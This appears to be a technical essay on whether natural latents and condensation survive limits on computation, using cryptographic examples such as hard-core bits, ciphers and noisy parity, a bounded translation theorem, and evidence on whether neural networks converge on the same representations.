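The proof of the theorem suggests translating a value of Bob's latent by using Bob's model to generate an example of $X_1$ that fits it, then applying $f_1$. In the exact case, every such example gives the same answer, so translation is feasible whenever both steps are. In the example with primes, generating $X_1$ is easy and applying $f_1$ is hard. For other models, generating $X_1$ could be the hard step, because a model can assign the right probabilities even when there is no fast way to sample from them.

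## Can cryptography hide a natural latent from a bounded observer?

If two observables contain the same product of two primes, an observer who cannot factor it can still see that they resemble each other. Standard cryptographic tools can hide that resemblance too.

### An order that no efficient observer can detect

Suppose headquarters gives several garrisons the same order and sends each one a separate public message. The order is a fair bit $b$, where 0 means "hold" and 1 means "attack". For garrison $i$, headquarters draws two random 256-bit strings, $s_i$ and $r_i$, and publishes

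$$X_i = (f(s_i),\ r_i,\ b \oplus \langle s_i, r_i\rangle).$$

Here $f$ is a one-way permutation and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. The mask $\langle s_i, r_i\rangle$ is Goldreich and Levin's hard-core bit, the parity of the bits of $s_i$ at the positions where $r_i$ has a 1. If $s = 101$ and $r = 110$, the mask is 1, so the order "attack" appears as 0.

A single message determines the order $b$. Because $f$ is a permutation, $f(s_i)$ can come from only one $s_i$. That string and $r_i$ give the mask, and removing the mask from the last bit leaves $b$. The order also mediates between the messages, because headquarters draws fresh strings for each garrison, so one message gives no information about another to anyone who knows $b$. The order is therefore an exact natural latent.

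Each message is 513 bits long, so $n$ messages made of coin tosses would have $513n$ bits of entropy. Headquarters makes only $512n + 1$ random binary choices, and the messages determine all of them. The KL divergence of the messages from coin tosses is therefore

$$513n - (512n + 1) = n - 1 \text{ bits}.$$

Each message on its own is exactly uniform, but a thousand messages together are 999 bits away from uniform. An observer with unlimited computation would detect the difference because all thousand decode to the same bit, which would happen to random strings with probability $2^{-999}$.

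An efficient test can use almost none of these 999 bits. Every set of $n$ messages that can occur is $2^{n-1}$ times as likely as it would be under coin tosses, and every other set is impossible. The divergence therefore comes entirely from which sets can occur, and checking that requires comparing the hidden bits.

The hybrid argument replaces the last bit of each message with a coin toss, one message at a time. A test that could detect any single replacement could also tell a hard-core bit from a coin toss, because the tester can generate all the other messages. After $n-1$ replacements, only one message still contains the order, and that message is uniform because the order is a fair coin toss. So if no efficient test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against one hard-core bit, none has an advantage above $(n-1)\varepsilon$ against all $n$ messages. For a thousand messages and $\varepsilon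 = 2^{-60}$, that bound is less than $10^{-15}$.

An efficient observer therefore treats the messages as independent, so a constant looks like a natural latent for them. The hidden latent can be much longer than one bit. Headquarters can hide a million-bit document by applying $f$ to $s_i$ a million times, publishing the final value and masking each bit of the document with the hard-core bit of a different earlier value. The divergence is then a million bits for every message after the first, and efficient tests still fail to detect the dependence.

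The choice of $f$ determines whether the obstacle is the computation needed to run a program that reads the order from a message or the computation needed to find one. For a one-way permutation in general, there may be no fast program that does this. If $f$ is RSA with a fixed public key, a fast program exists because it can contain the private key and use it to invert $f$, but an outsider cannot find that program. As with the secret in noisy parity, the key counts as structure in the epiplexity once there are enough messages to make up for its length.

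### A translation that works in only one direction

Now let both observables equal $f(s)$, where $s$ is a random 256-bit string. Alice's latent is $s$ and Bob's is $f(s)$. Each latent determines both observables, so each mediates between them. Either observable determines both $s$ and $f(s)$, so both latents are also redundant. By the theorem on natural latents, each latent has zero entropy given the other.

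Alice can compute Bob's latent with one evaluation of $f$, but Bob would have to invert a one-way function to compute Alice's. Finzi and colleagues proved the same asymmetry for the order of data.

Alice can have $s$ as a latent even though Alice, like Bob, cannot work it out from the data, because Wentworth and Lorell require only that a reasoner have a model that generates the observables with the right probabilities. Alice's model draws $s$, computes $f(s)$ and outputs it twice. Bob's model draws a random string and outputs that twice. Because $f$ is a permutation, the two models give exactly the same distribution, and both run quickly.

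In practice, Alice's latent would be an unused part of the model unless Alice chose $s$ or has a private key for $f$. A two-part code would also favor Bob's model, which is shorter by the length of the program for $f$. Two learners with the same data and similar computers are therefore unlikely to end up in this situation. It arises when only one party knows a secret about how the data were generated.

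### A latent that is natural only for bounded observers

A cipher can also make a latent look natural when it is not. Let $t$ be a visible label, $s$ a random 256-bit key, and $E(j,s)$ the 256-bit block that results from encrypting the number $j$ with that key. The observables are

$$X_1 = (t,\ E(1,s),\ E(2,s)), \qquad X_2 = (t,\ E(3,s),\ E(4,s)).$$

Anyone can read the label $t$ from either observable. No efficient test can distinguish the four blocks together from 1,024 coin tosses, so once an efficient observer knows $t$, neither observable helps it predict the other. The label therefore passes every check of mediation and redundancy that such an observer can run.

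An observer with unlimited computation can recover $s$ from each observable, because two blocks almost certainly rule out every key but one. The observables therefore still share about 256 bits given $t$. The natural latent is the pair $(t, s)$, but a bounded observer finds only $t$.

Everyday internet traffic has roughly this form. Two packets from one encrypted connection have the same visible address, and the same key encrypts their contents. A network engineer can treat packets with the same address as otherwise unrelated without losing anything.

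The construction does not work with every pseudorandom generator. For example, a generator could use the first half of its seed for $X_1$ and the second half for $X_2$. Its output would still be pseudorandom, but the two parts would be truly independent and $t$ would be natural for all observers, including unbounded ones.

With a shorter output, the unlimited observer can fail to find an exact natural latent. Suppose the generator stretches 256 bits to only 320 and puts 160 in each observable. If it behaves like a random function, the two pieces share about $160 + 160 - 256 = 64$ bits, but neither determines the seed. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) describes how to find the largest variable that two observables both determine. The method builds a graph that links each value of $X_1$ to every value of $X_2$ that can occur with it. The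 variable is the connected component that contains the observed pair. For each value of $t$, a given left piece can occur with about $2^{96}$ right pieces, so the links almost certainly join all the pieces into one component. The components then correspond exactly to the values of $t$, so $t$ is the most that the observables both determine, and it leaves about 64 bits of dependence unexplained.

Translation still works for $t$ in both versions because $t$ is a redundant variable, so every true mediator determines it. A bounded observer who takes $t$ for a natural latent is wrong only in believing that it accounts for everything the observables share.

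### Facts that physics fixes but no one can feasibly derive

*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, 2025) uses encryption to argue that facts about minds may not be efficiently derivable from physical facts. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. To someone without the key, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings.

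Taylor assumes that every physical state of the universe fixes one mental state, so that there is a function $h$ from physical states to mental states. The argument then goes in small steps, starting from a thought experiment by Scott Aaronson:

1. A digital computer can be conscious, for instance when it simulates a brain.
2. The simulation is still conscious if it runs under homomorphic encryption with the key nearby. Decrypting the output gives exactly what the ordinary simulation would have produced.
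3. Moving the key a centimeter further away makes no difference, and neither does repeating this until the key is a light-year away.
4. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either, because a mind here cannot depend on an event it has no way of observing.

The encrypted mind's physical state determines its beliefs through a function $h$. But if the encryption is secure against quantum computers, $h$ cannot be computed efficiently.

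Taylor sees three ways to respond. Perhaps there is no efficient way to derive the mind's beliefs from anything real. Perhaps whatever underlies physics can compute more than physics can. Or perhaps reality contains high-level facts as well as physical ones. The first seems least satisfactory to Taylor, because experience would then require a hard computation that happens nowhere.

J Bostock, a reader of the post, found the first response the most natural, and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. Bostock also wondered whether encryption makes much difference, since it only relabels the computer's states. Bostock suggested that an observer who can work out the causal structure of an ordinary brain might do the same for an encrypted one, once they find the right abstractions. Taylor answered that finding those abstractions is the intractable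 part. Another reader added that an observer can watch an ordinary brain's inputs and outputs and notice when it returns to a similar state, but that encryption removes both clues.

Another suggestion was that the observer could use the public key to encrypt a copy of itself, which could then examine the mind from inside. The copy might learn everything, but its report would also be encrypted.

Someone else compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks to a given person, and computing that appearance from the individual particles might be infeasible, yet nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor doubted that the rainbow is hard in the same sense, and thought that any account of one case should also cover the other. The comparison exposes a gap in the argument. The computer carries out every step of the simulated brain's computation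 in encrypted form and leaves out only the decoding. A hard computation is missing only if experience requires that decoding, and the argument does not show that it does.

Adele Lopez proposed leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and reasons about them. This example is enough to make the point about high-level facts. Whether the robot has detected a wall is a fact about the computer's memory, but no outsider can feasibly derive it when the simulation is encrypted.

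The robot's knowledge of the wall is redundant, because the encrypted memory at each of two different times determines it, but it is not yet a natural latent. If the program uses no fresh randomness, the later memory is a function of the earlier one, and the two share far more information than the robot's knowledge of the wall. Headquarters avoids this in its messages by using new random strings for each garrison.

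### Are these cases only artificial?

Headquarters chose its masks to hide the order, but nobody chose the properties of a gas to hide its temperature, which is proportional to the average energy of its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle, in which almost any small patch shows the bicycle's color. The masked messages are also fragile. If noise flips 1% of the bits, $f(s_i)$ survives intact in only about 8% of messages, and one wrong bit in $f(s_i)$ leads to an unrelated $s_i$, so even an unlimited observer would learn almost nothing about the order from one noisy message.

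Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that nature may contain such barriers anyway. Their example is Huntington's disease, in which the number of repeats in a stretch of DNA predicts how early a patient will die. They claim that the state of the brain, which lies between the gene and the symptoms, does not allow this prediction, just as a ciphertext between sender and receiver reveals nothing. The example is weak, because brain scans show a region called the striatum shrinking years before the symptoms start.

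They also imagine an animal with 60 neurons that moves its right limb when it sees red and its left when it sees green. The neurons show a new pattern on almost every trial, and seeing all $2^{60}$ patterns at one a second would take longer than the age of the universe. But this limits only an observer who must learn each pattern separately. Suppose the color is encoded as the parity of certain neurons. Any smaller subset of those neurons would reveal nothing about the color, yet Gaussian elimination would find the rule after slightly more than 60 varied trials.

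The animal's own limb responds to the color, so a fast decoder must exist somewhere in its body, and researchers could copy it. Herzog and colleagues reply that even eight neurons can be connected in more ways than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. But researchers need to find only the actual wiring, which for sixty neurons means checking 3,600 possible connections. In general, a latent that affects something else in nature is harder to hide than one whose key nobody has.

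Herzog and colleagues accept that whether such barriers exist is an empirical question. They cite David Krakauer's argument that cryptography may be ubiquitous in biological systems, where it would at least have a purpose.

Statistical problems can hide natural latents without a cipher. Suppose one record lists who knows whom among a million people, and another lists who has phoned whom among the same people. Both are random except that the same small group is fully connected in each. If the group is larger than any fully connected group that chance would produce, either record determines its members, and the records are independent given the members. The group is therefore very nearly a natural latent. But if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the population, no known polynomial-time method can find it from either record or from both together.

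More records would reveal the group, however. With 20 independent records, only about one pair in a million is linked in all of them by chance, so a typical person has about one such link, while each member of a group of 40 has at least 39. Extra messages from headquarters would not help an efficient observer in this way. This supports the objection to some extent, because the latents people care about, such as temperature, usually show up in many places.

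Noisy parity is a better counterexample. A random secret, the same for every batch of data, selects some of the positions in a 1,000-bit string. Each observable is a batch of 3,000 random strings, each labeled with the parity of its selected bits, and 10% of the labels are wrong. One batch almost certainly determines the secret, and the batches are independent given the secret. If noisy parity is hard, an efficient observer finds nothing, however many batches it sees. The secret is a latent that tolerates noise, and a hidden Markov model with a few thousand states can generate the data for any particular secret. But nobody has shown that a natural process does anything similar.

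Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, found hardness in a setting with no secrets at all. The observer receives the complete table of probabilities for two variables and has to find the entropy of the smallest mediator. Here is a small example:

| | $Y=1$ | $Y=2$ | $Y=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| $X=2$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
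| $X=3$ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

$X$ itself is a mediator with 1.58 bits of entropy. A latent that records only whether $X$ is 3 has 0.92 bits and also mediates, because the four entries at the top left form a rectangle in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent. For any mediator, the pairs that can occur with a given value form a rectangle like this. Looking for small mediators therefore leads to looking for large rectangles of positive entries, and finding the largest one is NP-complete. The result still holds when every entry in the table is positive.

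This is weaker evidence about natural latents than it may seem. An exact natural latent is easy to find from a table by tracing the connected components and checking that the variables are independent within each one. When it exists, it is also the smallest mediator, so the hard tables are ones that have no exact natural latent. The proof also rules out only efficient methods that are always very accurate, to within 0.00005 bits for a table with 10,000 positive entries, and a learner could do well with much less accuracy. For headquarters' messages, the difficulty begins with the table itself, which would have $2^{1026}$ entries for two messages.

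Physics offers evidence on both sides. *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (2025) proves that, for some states, the time even a quantum computer needs to identify the phase grows exponentially with the correlation range. But those states have what the paper calls "several peculiar properties". In many physical settings, simple local measurements or known quantum algorithms are enough to identify the phase.

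Observers can also detect different structure when no problem involved is intractable. If 2,000 people in a million all know one another, an observer who only counts each person's acquaintances cannot pick out the group, but one who computes the largest eigenvalue of the table of who knows whom can detect it. Such differences seem more likely than one-way functions to matter for ordinary learners.

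The cryptographic examples depend on assumptions that could fail. A large quantum computer could invert the best-known candidates for one-way permutations. Headquarters could use a lattice-based public-key scheme instead, and the order would still be very nearly a natural latent. But attacks can weaken newer schemes too. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. Halving 128 bits would reduce a search of $2^{128}$ steps to one of $2^{64}$. A better algorithm can therefore let a bounded observer find a hidden latent even though the data have not changed.

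Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that learners converge, such as researchers' success in grafting and merging separate neural networks. This suggests that the networks represent the world in similar ways, and it is good evidence that they often find the same latents. It cannot show how many natural latents they all miss, because a latent hidden from every network would not appear in the comparison.

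## Can natural latents be redefined for bounded learners?

Wentworth and Lorell proved that a natural latent is a function of any other reasoner's mediator, but computing that function may be infeasible. Replacing $K$ with $K^t$ throughout the single-string version of their theory, which measures everything in program lengths, does not fix this problem. A different repair works for the version based on probability.

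### Why a time limit breaks the proof

The proof for strings repeatedly uses the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity,

$$K(x,y) \approx K(x) + K(y \mid x),$$

which holds up to logarithmic terms. The rule is also called symmetry of information, because swapping $x$ and $y$ on the right gives the same total.

Half of the rule is easy, because a program for $x$ followed by a program that turns $x$ into $y$ describes the pair. For the other half, suppose the pair has a $k$-bit program, and that $x$ appears in about $2^m$ pairs with programs that short. Someone who has $x$ can then specify $y$ by its position in the list of $x$'s partners, which takes $m$ bits. There are only about $2^k$ such pairs, so at most about $2^{k-m}$ strings can have that many partners, and $x$ can be specified by its position in a list of those strings, which takes $k-m$ bits. Together the two descriptions take $k$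 bits. But making either list means running all the $k$-bit programs, which takes exponential time even if each program is fast.

According to Semenov and colleagues, Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that the chain rule fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, let $f$ be a one-way permutation, $x$ a random 256-bit string and $y = f(x)$. A fast program that outputs both $x$ and $y$ needs about 256 bits plus the code for $f$. Since $y$ is also a random 256-bit string, describing it alone takes about 256 bits. If the chain rule held, a fast program of perhaps 20 bits could turn $y$ into $x$. Anyone could then invert $f$ by running about two million short programs on $y$ and checking each output with $f$.

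The same strings show that the theorem itself is false under a time limit. If both observables equal $y$, then $x$ and $y$ each satisfy the time-bounded versions of mediation and redundancy, but no short, fast program computes $x$ from $y$.

A limit on memory causes much less trouble than a limit on time. Longpré proved that symmetry of information holds when programs have limited memory but unlimited time. An observer with those resources can invert a one-way function by trying every input, because it can erase each failed attempt before making the next. The theorem for strings should therefore also hold for observers limited only in memory.

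More recent work has recovered parts of the rule under a time limit. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of it for a probabilistic version of $K^t$, in which programs have access to random bits. This form requires an efficient algorithm that can tell strings with short, fast programs from strings without them, and no such algorithm exists if one-way functions do. The paper also uses a weak form, in which adding a uniformly random string to $x$ usually produces a pair of high complexity. The weak form might help with the random details in an observable, but it does not apply to the counterexample above, which adds a string that $x$ completely determines.

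### A definition with limits on computation

The probabilistic version does not need the chain rule. Let $\Lambda$ be Alice's latent and $M$ be Bob's mediator for two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Three conditions replace the original ones:

- **Reading:** Fast programs $f_1$ and $f_2$ compute $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively, each with a probability of error of at most $e$.
- **Mediation:** No efficient test has an advantage above $d$ in telling the real pair $(X_1, X_2)$ from a pair drawn independently given $M$.
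- **Sampling:** A fast program can draw a fresh $X_1$ given $M$.

To translate $M$ into Alice's latent, draw a fresh example $X_1'$ from $M$ and apply $f_1$. The chance that this gives the wrong answer is small, for the following reasons:

1. On real data, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are both correct with probability at least $1 - 2e$. They therefore disagree with probability at most $2e$.
2. Checking whether they agree is an efficient test. On independent draws they can therefore disagree with probability at most $2e + d$, or the test's advantage would exceed $d$.
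3. The fresh $X_1'$ depends only on $M$, so $X_1'$ and the real $X_2$ are independent draws given $M$. It follows that $f_1(X_1')$ and $f_2(X_2)$ disagree with probability at most $2e + d$.
4. Since $f_2(X_2)$ differs from $\Lambda$ with probability at most $e$,

$$\Pr[f_1(X_1') \ne \Lambda] \le 3e + d.$$

With $e$ at 1% and $d$ at one in a million, the translation is wrong at most about 3% of the time. This bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose headquarters sends a random one-bit order to two garrisons, and noise flips each copy with probability 1%. The second garrison's copy is an exact mediator. If we use it to sample a new version of the first garrison's copy, the sample differs from the order about 2.9% of the time. Drawing many samples and taking the most common value reduces the error to 1%.

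The new definition has a stricter reading condition than the original, because the functions must be fast, but a looser mediation condition. If the observables share only 0.01 bits given $M$, a standard inequality limits every test's advantage to about 6%, so a good mediator in the original sense is also good in the new one. However, a mediator that passes every efficient test may still leave a lot of shared information unexplained.

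The masked orders that headquarters sent to its garrisons are an extreme case, because even a constant counts as a mediator for them. By the bound above, any latent that fast programs can read from each message must be almost as easy to guess without seeing a message. The new definition therefore excludes the hidden order, and it correctly implies that an efficient observer can find nothing else in those messages.

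If Alice's and Bob's latents both meet all three conditions, each can be translated efficiently into the other.

The sampling condition may be the hardest to meet in practice, but Bob doesn't need to sample exactly. He can use a fast generator whose output distribution may not be exactly right, as long as no efficient test can distinguish the real pair from one in which the generator's output replaces $X_1$. The proof is the same, except that this condition replaces steps 2 and 3.

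### Stronger and weaker observers

The test in step 2 has to run both of Alice's programs, so Bob's mediator must pass tests that use at least that much computation. If Alice's programs take a million steps each and Bob's mediator passes every test of up to a billion steps, Alice's latent can be read from Bob's mediator. But drawing a fresh $X_1$ may take more computation than Alice has available, in which case Bob has to do the translating.

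The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. In an earlier example, two observables contained the same visible label and blocks encrypted with the same secret key. A weak observer treats the label as a mediator. A strong enough observer can read the label and the key, so it can recover the weak observer's latent. But the label contains no information about the key, so no amount of computation could recover the strong observer's latent from it.

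This derivation does not show that latents meeting the three conditions exist in any particular data. Two flips of a coin with unknown bias, for example, have no useful natural latent under either definition. It also does not show that a learner can find $M$, the generator or the reading programs, since noisy parity suggests that a model can be infeasible to find even when running it takes little compute.

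Vanessa Kosoy has suggested another possible route. Kosoy had invented, but not yet published, efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity, and was interested in whether the theory for strings would carry over to them.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share, so there was none for the three newspapers that all reported the weather when only two reported a football score. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many latents, each of which contributes to some of the observables. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) explains that condensation has the same aim as natural latents, which is to show that two agents who agree on some objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, should also share abstract concepts under certain further assumptions.

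*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares its theory to an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched. Storage doesn't count towards this total, so the same information can appear in several notebooks, but it is counted again for each one the clerk fetches.

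Suppose the weather takes 2 bits to record, the football score takes 3 and each newspaper's other stories take 10. The visitor wants the full contents of certain newspapers, and only newspapers 1 and 2 print the score. The table gives the number of bits fetched under three arrangements:

| Newspapers wanted | Separate notebooks for weather and score | Weather and score in one notebook | One notebook per newspaper | Lowest possible |
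|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| All three | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |

Only the first arrangement reaches the minimum for every request, which makes it a perfect condensation. It also separates the weather from the score, as a person probably would.

Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond. If we group any latent in one condensation with all the others that contribute to at least the same observables, this group and the matching group in the other condensation determine each other. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case. A natural latent corresponds to a condensation with one latent that contributes to every observable, plus a separate latent for each observable's own details.

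Perfect condensation requires that any single observable determine every latent that contributes to it. Gillen and Chiang find that clustered data come fairly close, because a single point gives a good idea of where its cluster is. But some data have no perfect condensation, such as two independent random bits and their exclusive-or. Any two of these three variables are independent, so a perfect condensation could not put anything in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks would take 3 bits, but the variables together have only 2 bits of entropy.

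Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore studies a looser condition, almost perfect condensation, in which it may take many observables to determine a latent. In one example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. It takes many sums to determine the biases because each sum reveals little about either die.

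Under the looser condition, two people's latents may not match one to one. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk whose latents record its position at chosen times. People who choose different times get different latents, but a few latents in one model approximately determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat also sees reasons to doubt that many natural examples, such as the colors at different points in a scene, satisfy even the looser condition.

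Demski notes that condensation "completely ignores computational cost" and counts only retrieval. Two agents could therefore both have perfect condensations but be able to translate between them in only one direction, as with a one-way permutation.

The bounded theorem covers part of this problem. For any two observables in a perfect condensation, the notebooks with both tags together form a mediator. If a fast program can generate one of the observables from those notebooks, then any latent that fast programs can read from both observables can also be computed from the notebooks. The bounded theorem is not a bounded version of Eisenstat's full theorem, which also handles information that has leaked from one latent into its neighbors.

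### Are natural abstractions the cheap ones?

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the wider project that natural latents belong to. They objected that its results ignored how minds represent information. Their example was also a one-way permutation. Claims that different minds share abstractions usually mean that translating between their representations is easy, which information theory alone cannot express. The reviewers thought the results might mostly carry over to a theory that accounted for computation, though important changes might be needed. Wentworth agreed completely and said representation had been the main focus of the past month's work. A later reviewer added that the project needed learning theory to work out which abstractions a mind can learn with limited data and computation.

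The bounded theorem suggests that the translation result does transfer, provided that sampling is feasible. It does not address another of the critics' objections, that the results depend on how one divides the world into observables. They described two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so either particle's position reveals the side. Physicists can also describe the pair by its center of mass and the separation between the particles, and in this example those two quantities share no information. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favors dividing the world by location. The critics were not convinced that this rules out the other description, which is also reasonable.

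Wentworth's main argument for convergence is that highly capable systems should use natural abstractions because other accurate methods require too many resources. A system could predict a gas by simulating every particle, but it would need exponentially more computation or data than one that used temperature and pressure. The argument is convincing for a gas, where a quick average over any region gives the temperature. It is weaker as a general claim, because an abstraction that takes little computation to use may still be infeasible to discover.

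A system can also perform well without representing its abstractions openly. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth pointed out that an optimal strategy could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt them at the output, so that everything in between looks like noise. Wentworth therefore expected convergence to come from how systems are selected. Evolution and training may favor strategies that still work after small changes to the data or the system's parameters. In the terms of the bounded theorem, a system with the key could generate observables from its encrypted mediator, but an outsider who saw only the mediator could not. Translation would then require access to the system's generator.

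Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, doubts that the world itself favors particular abstractions, and argues that systems converge on the same ones because they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. In one example, an agent playing a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for every pixel, but one that needs a short program will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the goal is instead a white border around a black square, an equally limited agent will use "border" and "middle".

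These categories are useful, but they are not natural latents of the pixels. The game starts from a random arrangement, so the pixels are independent and share no information to summarize. The example shows that people and machines can need concepts that the theorem on natural latents does not cover, though it does not refute the theorem.

Wentworth replied that systems must share an environment, but that capable systems with different senses or goals should still converge on the same abstractions. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Weaker systems would use only part of the same discrete set of natural abstractions. Wentworth accepted that a failure to converge across different constraints and goals would count strongly against the hypothesis.

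The bounded theorem supports a limited form of this reply. When two observers have the same observables, a weaker observer's readable latents remain available to a stronger one whose mediator passes the necessary tests. But the theorem does not show that the abstractions form a discrete set, or that the stronger observer would use the weaker observer's abstractions.

Martín Soto raised a related doubt in a conversation with Wentworth. Pressure seems natural to people who care about how a gas behaves on a large scale, but someone might care about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth answered that goals make little difference. Because the motion of a gas is chaotic, predicting where a particle will be much later would take extremely precise measurements. Without them, pressure, temperature and volume provide nearly everything useful for the prediction. Soto concluded that natural abstractions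 depend on an observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed.

Wentworth expects this dependence to fade as agents become more capable, because they can build instruments and learn new abstractions as needed. Soto found this plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for how much convergence to expect. Limits on computation make that question harder, since a better instrument does not help an observer who cannot analyze its readings.

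### Do networks of different sizes learn the same variables?

Neural networks of different sizes can serve as observers with different budgets that learn from the same data. Both small and large language models develop induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. But in 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on the same algebraic tasks could learn different representations, and in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data.

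In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that translation between networks can be feasible in practice. They trained a translator between two models that turn text into lists of numbers, without giving it any text that both models had processed. The translated lists were close to those the second model would have produced for the same text. This is good evidence that these models organize much of their information in similar ways, but the experiment did not directly test the effect of size.

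Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić examined network size more directly in 2026 and found that making networks deeper or wider can raise standard similarity scores even when the representations have not become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which inputs were close neighbors. That agreement is compatible with shared latents but does not identify any, and it could also reflect training on similar collections of human-made text and images.

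The bounded theorem suggests a more direct test. Suppose a small network can identify a document's topic from either half. A large model reads the second half and writes a new first half, and the small network then identifies the topic of each half. If its two answers agree much less often than they do for real documents, the large model has failed to capture some of the connection between the halves that the small network can detect.
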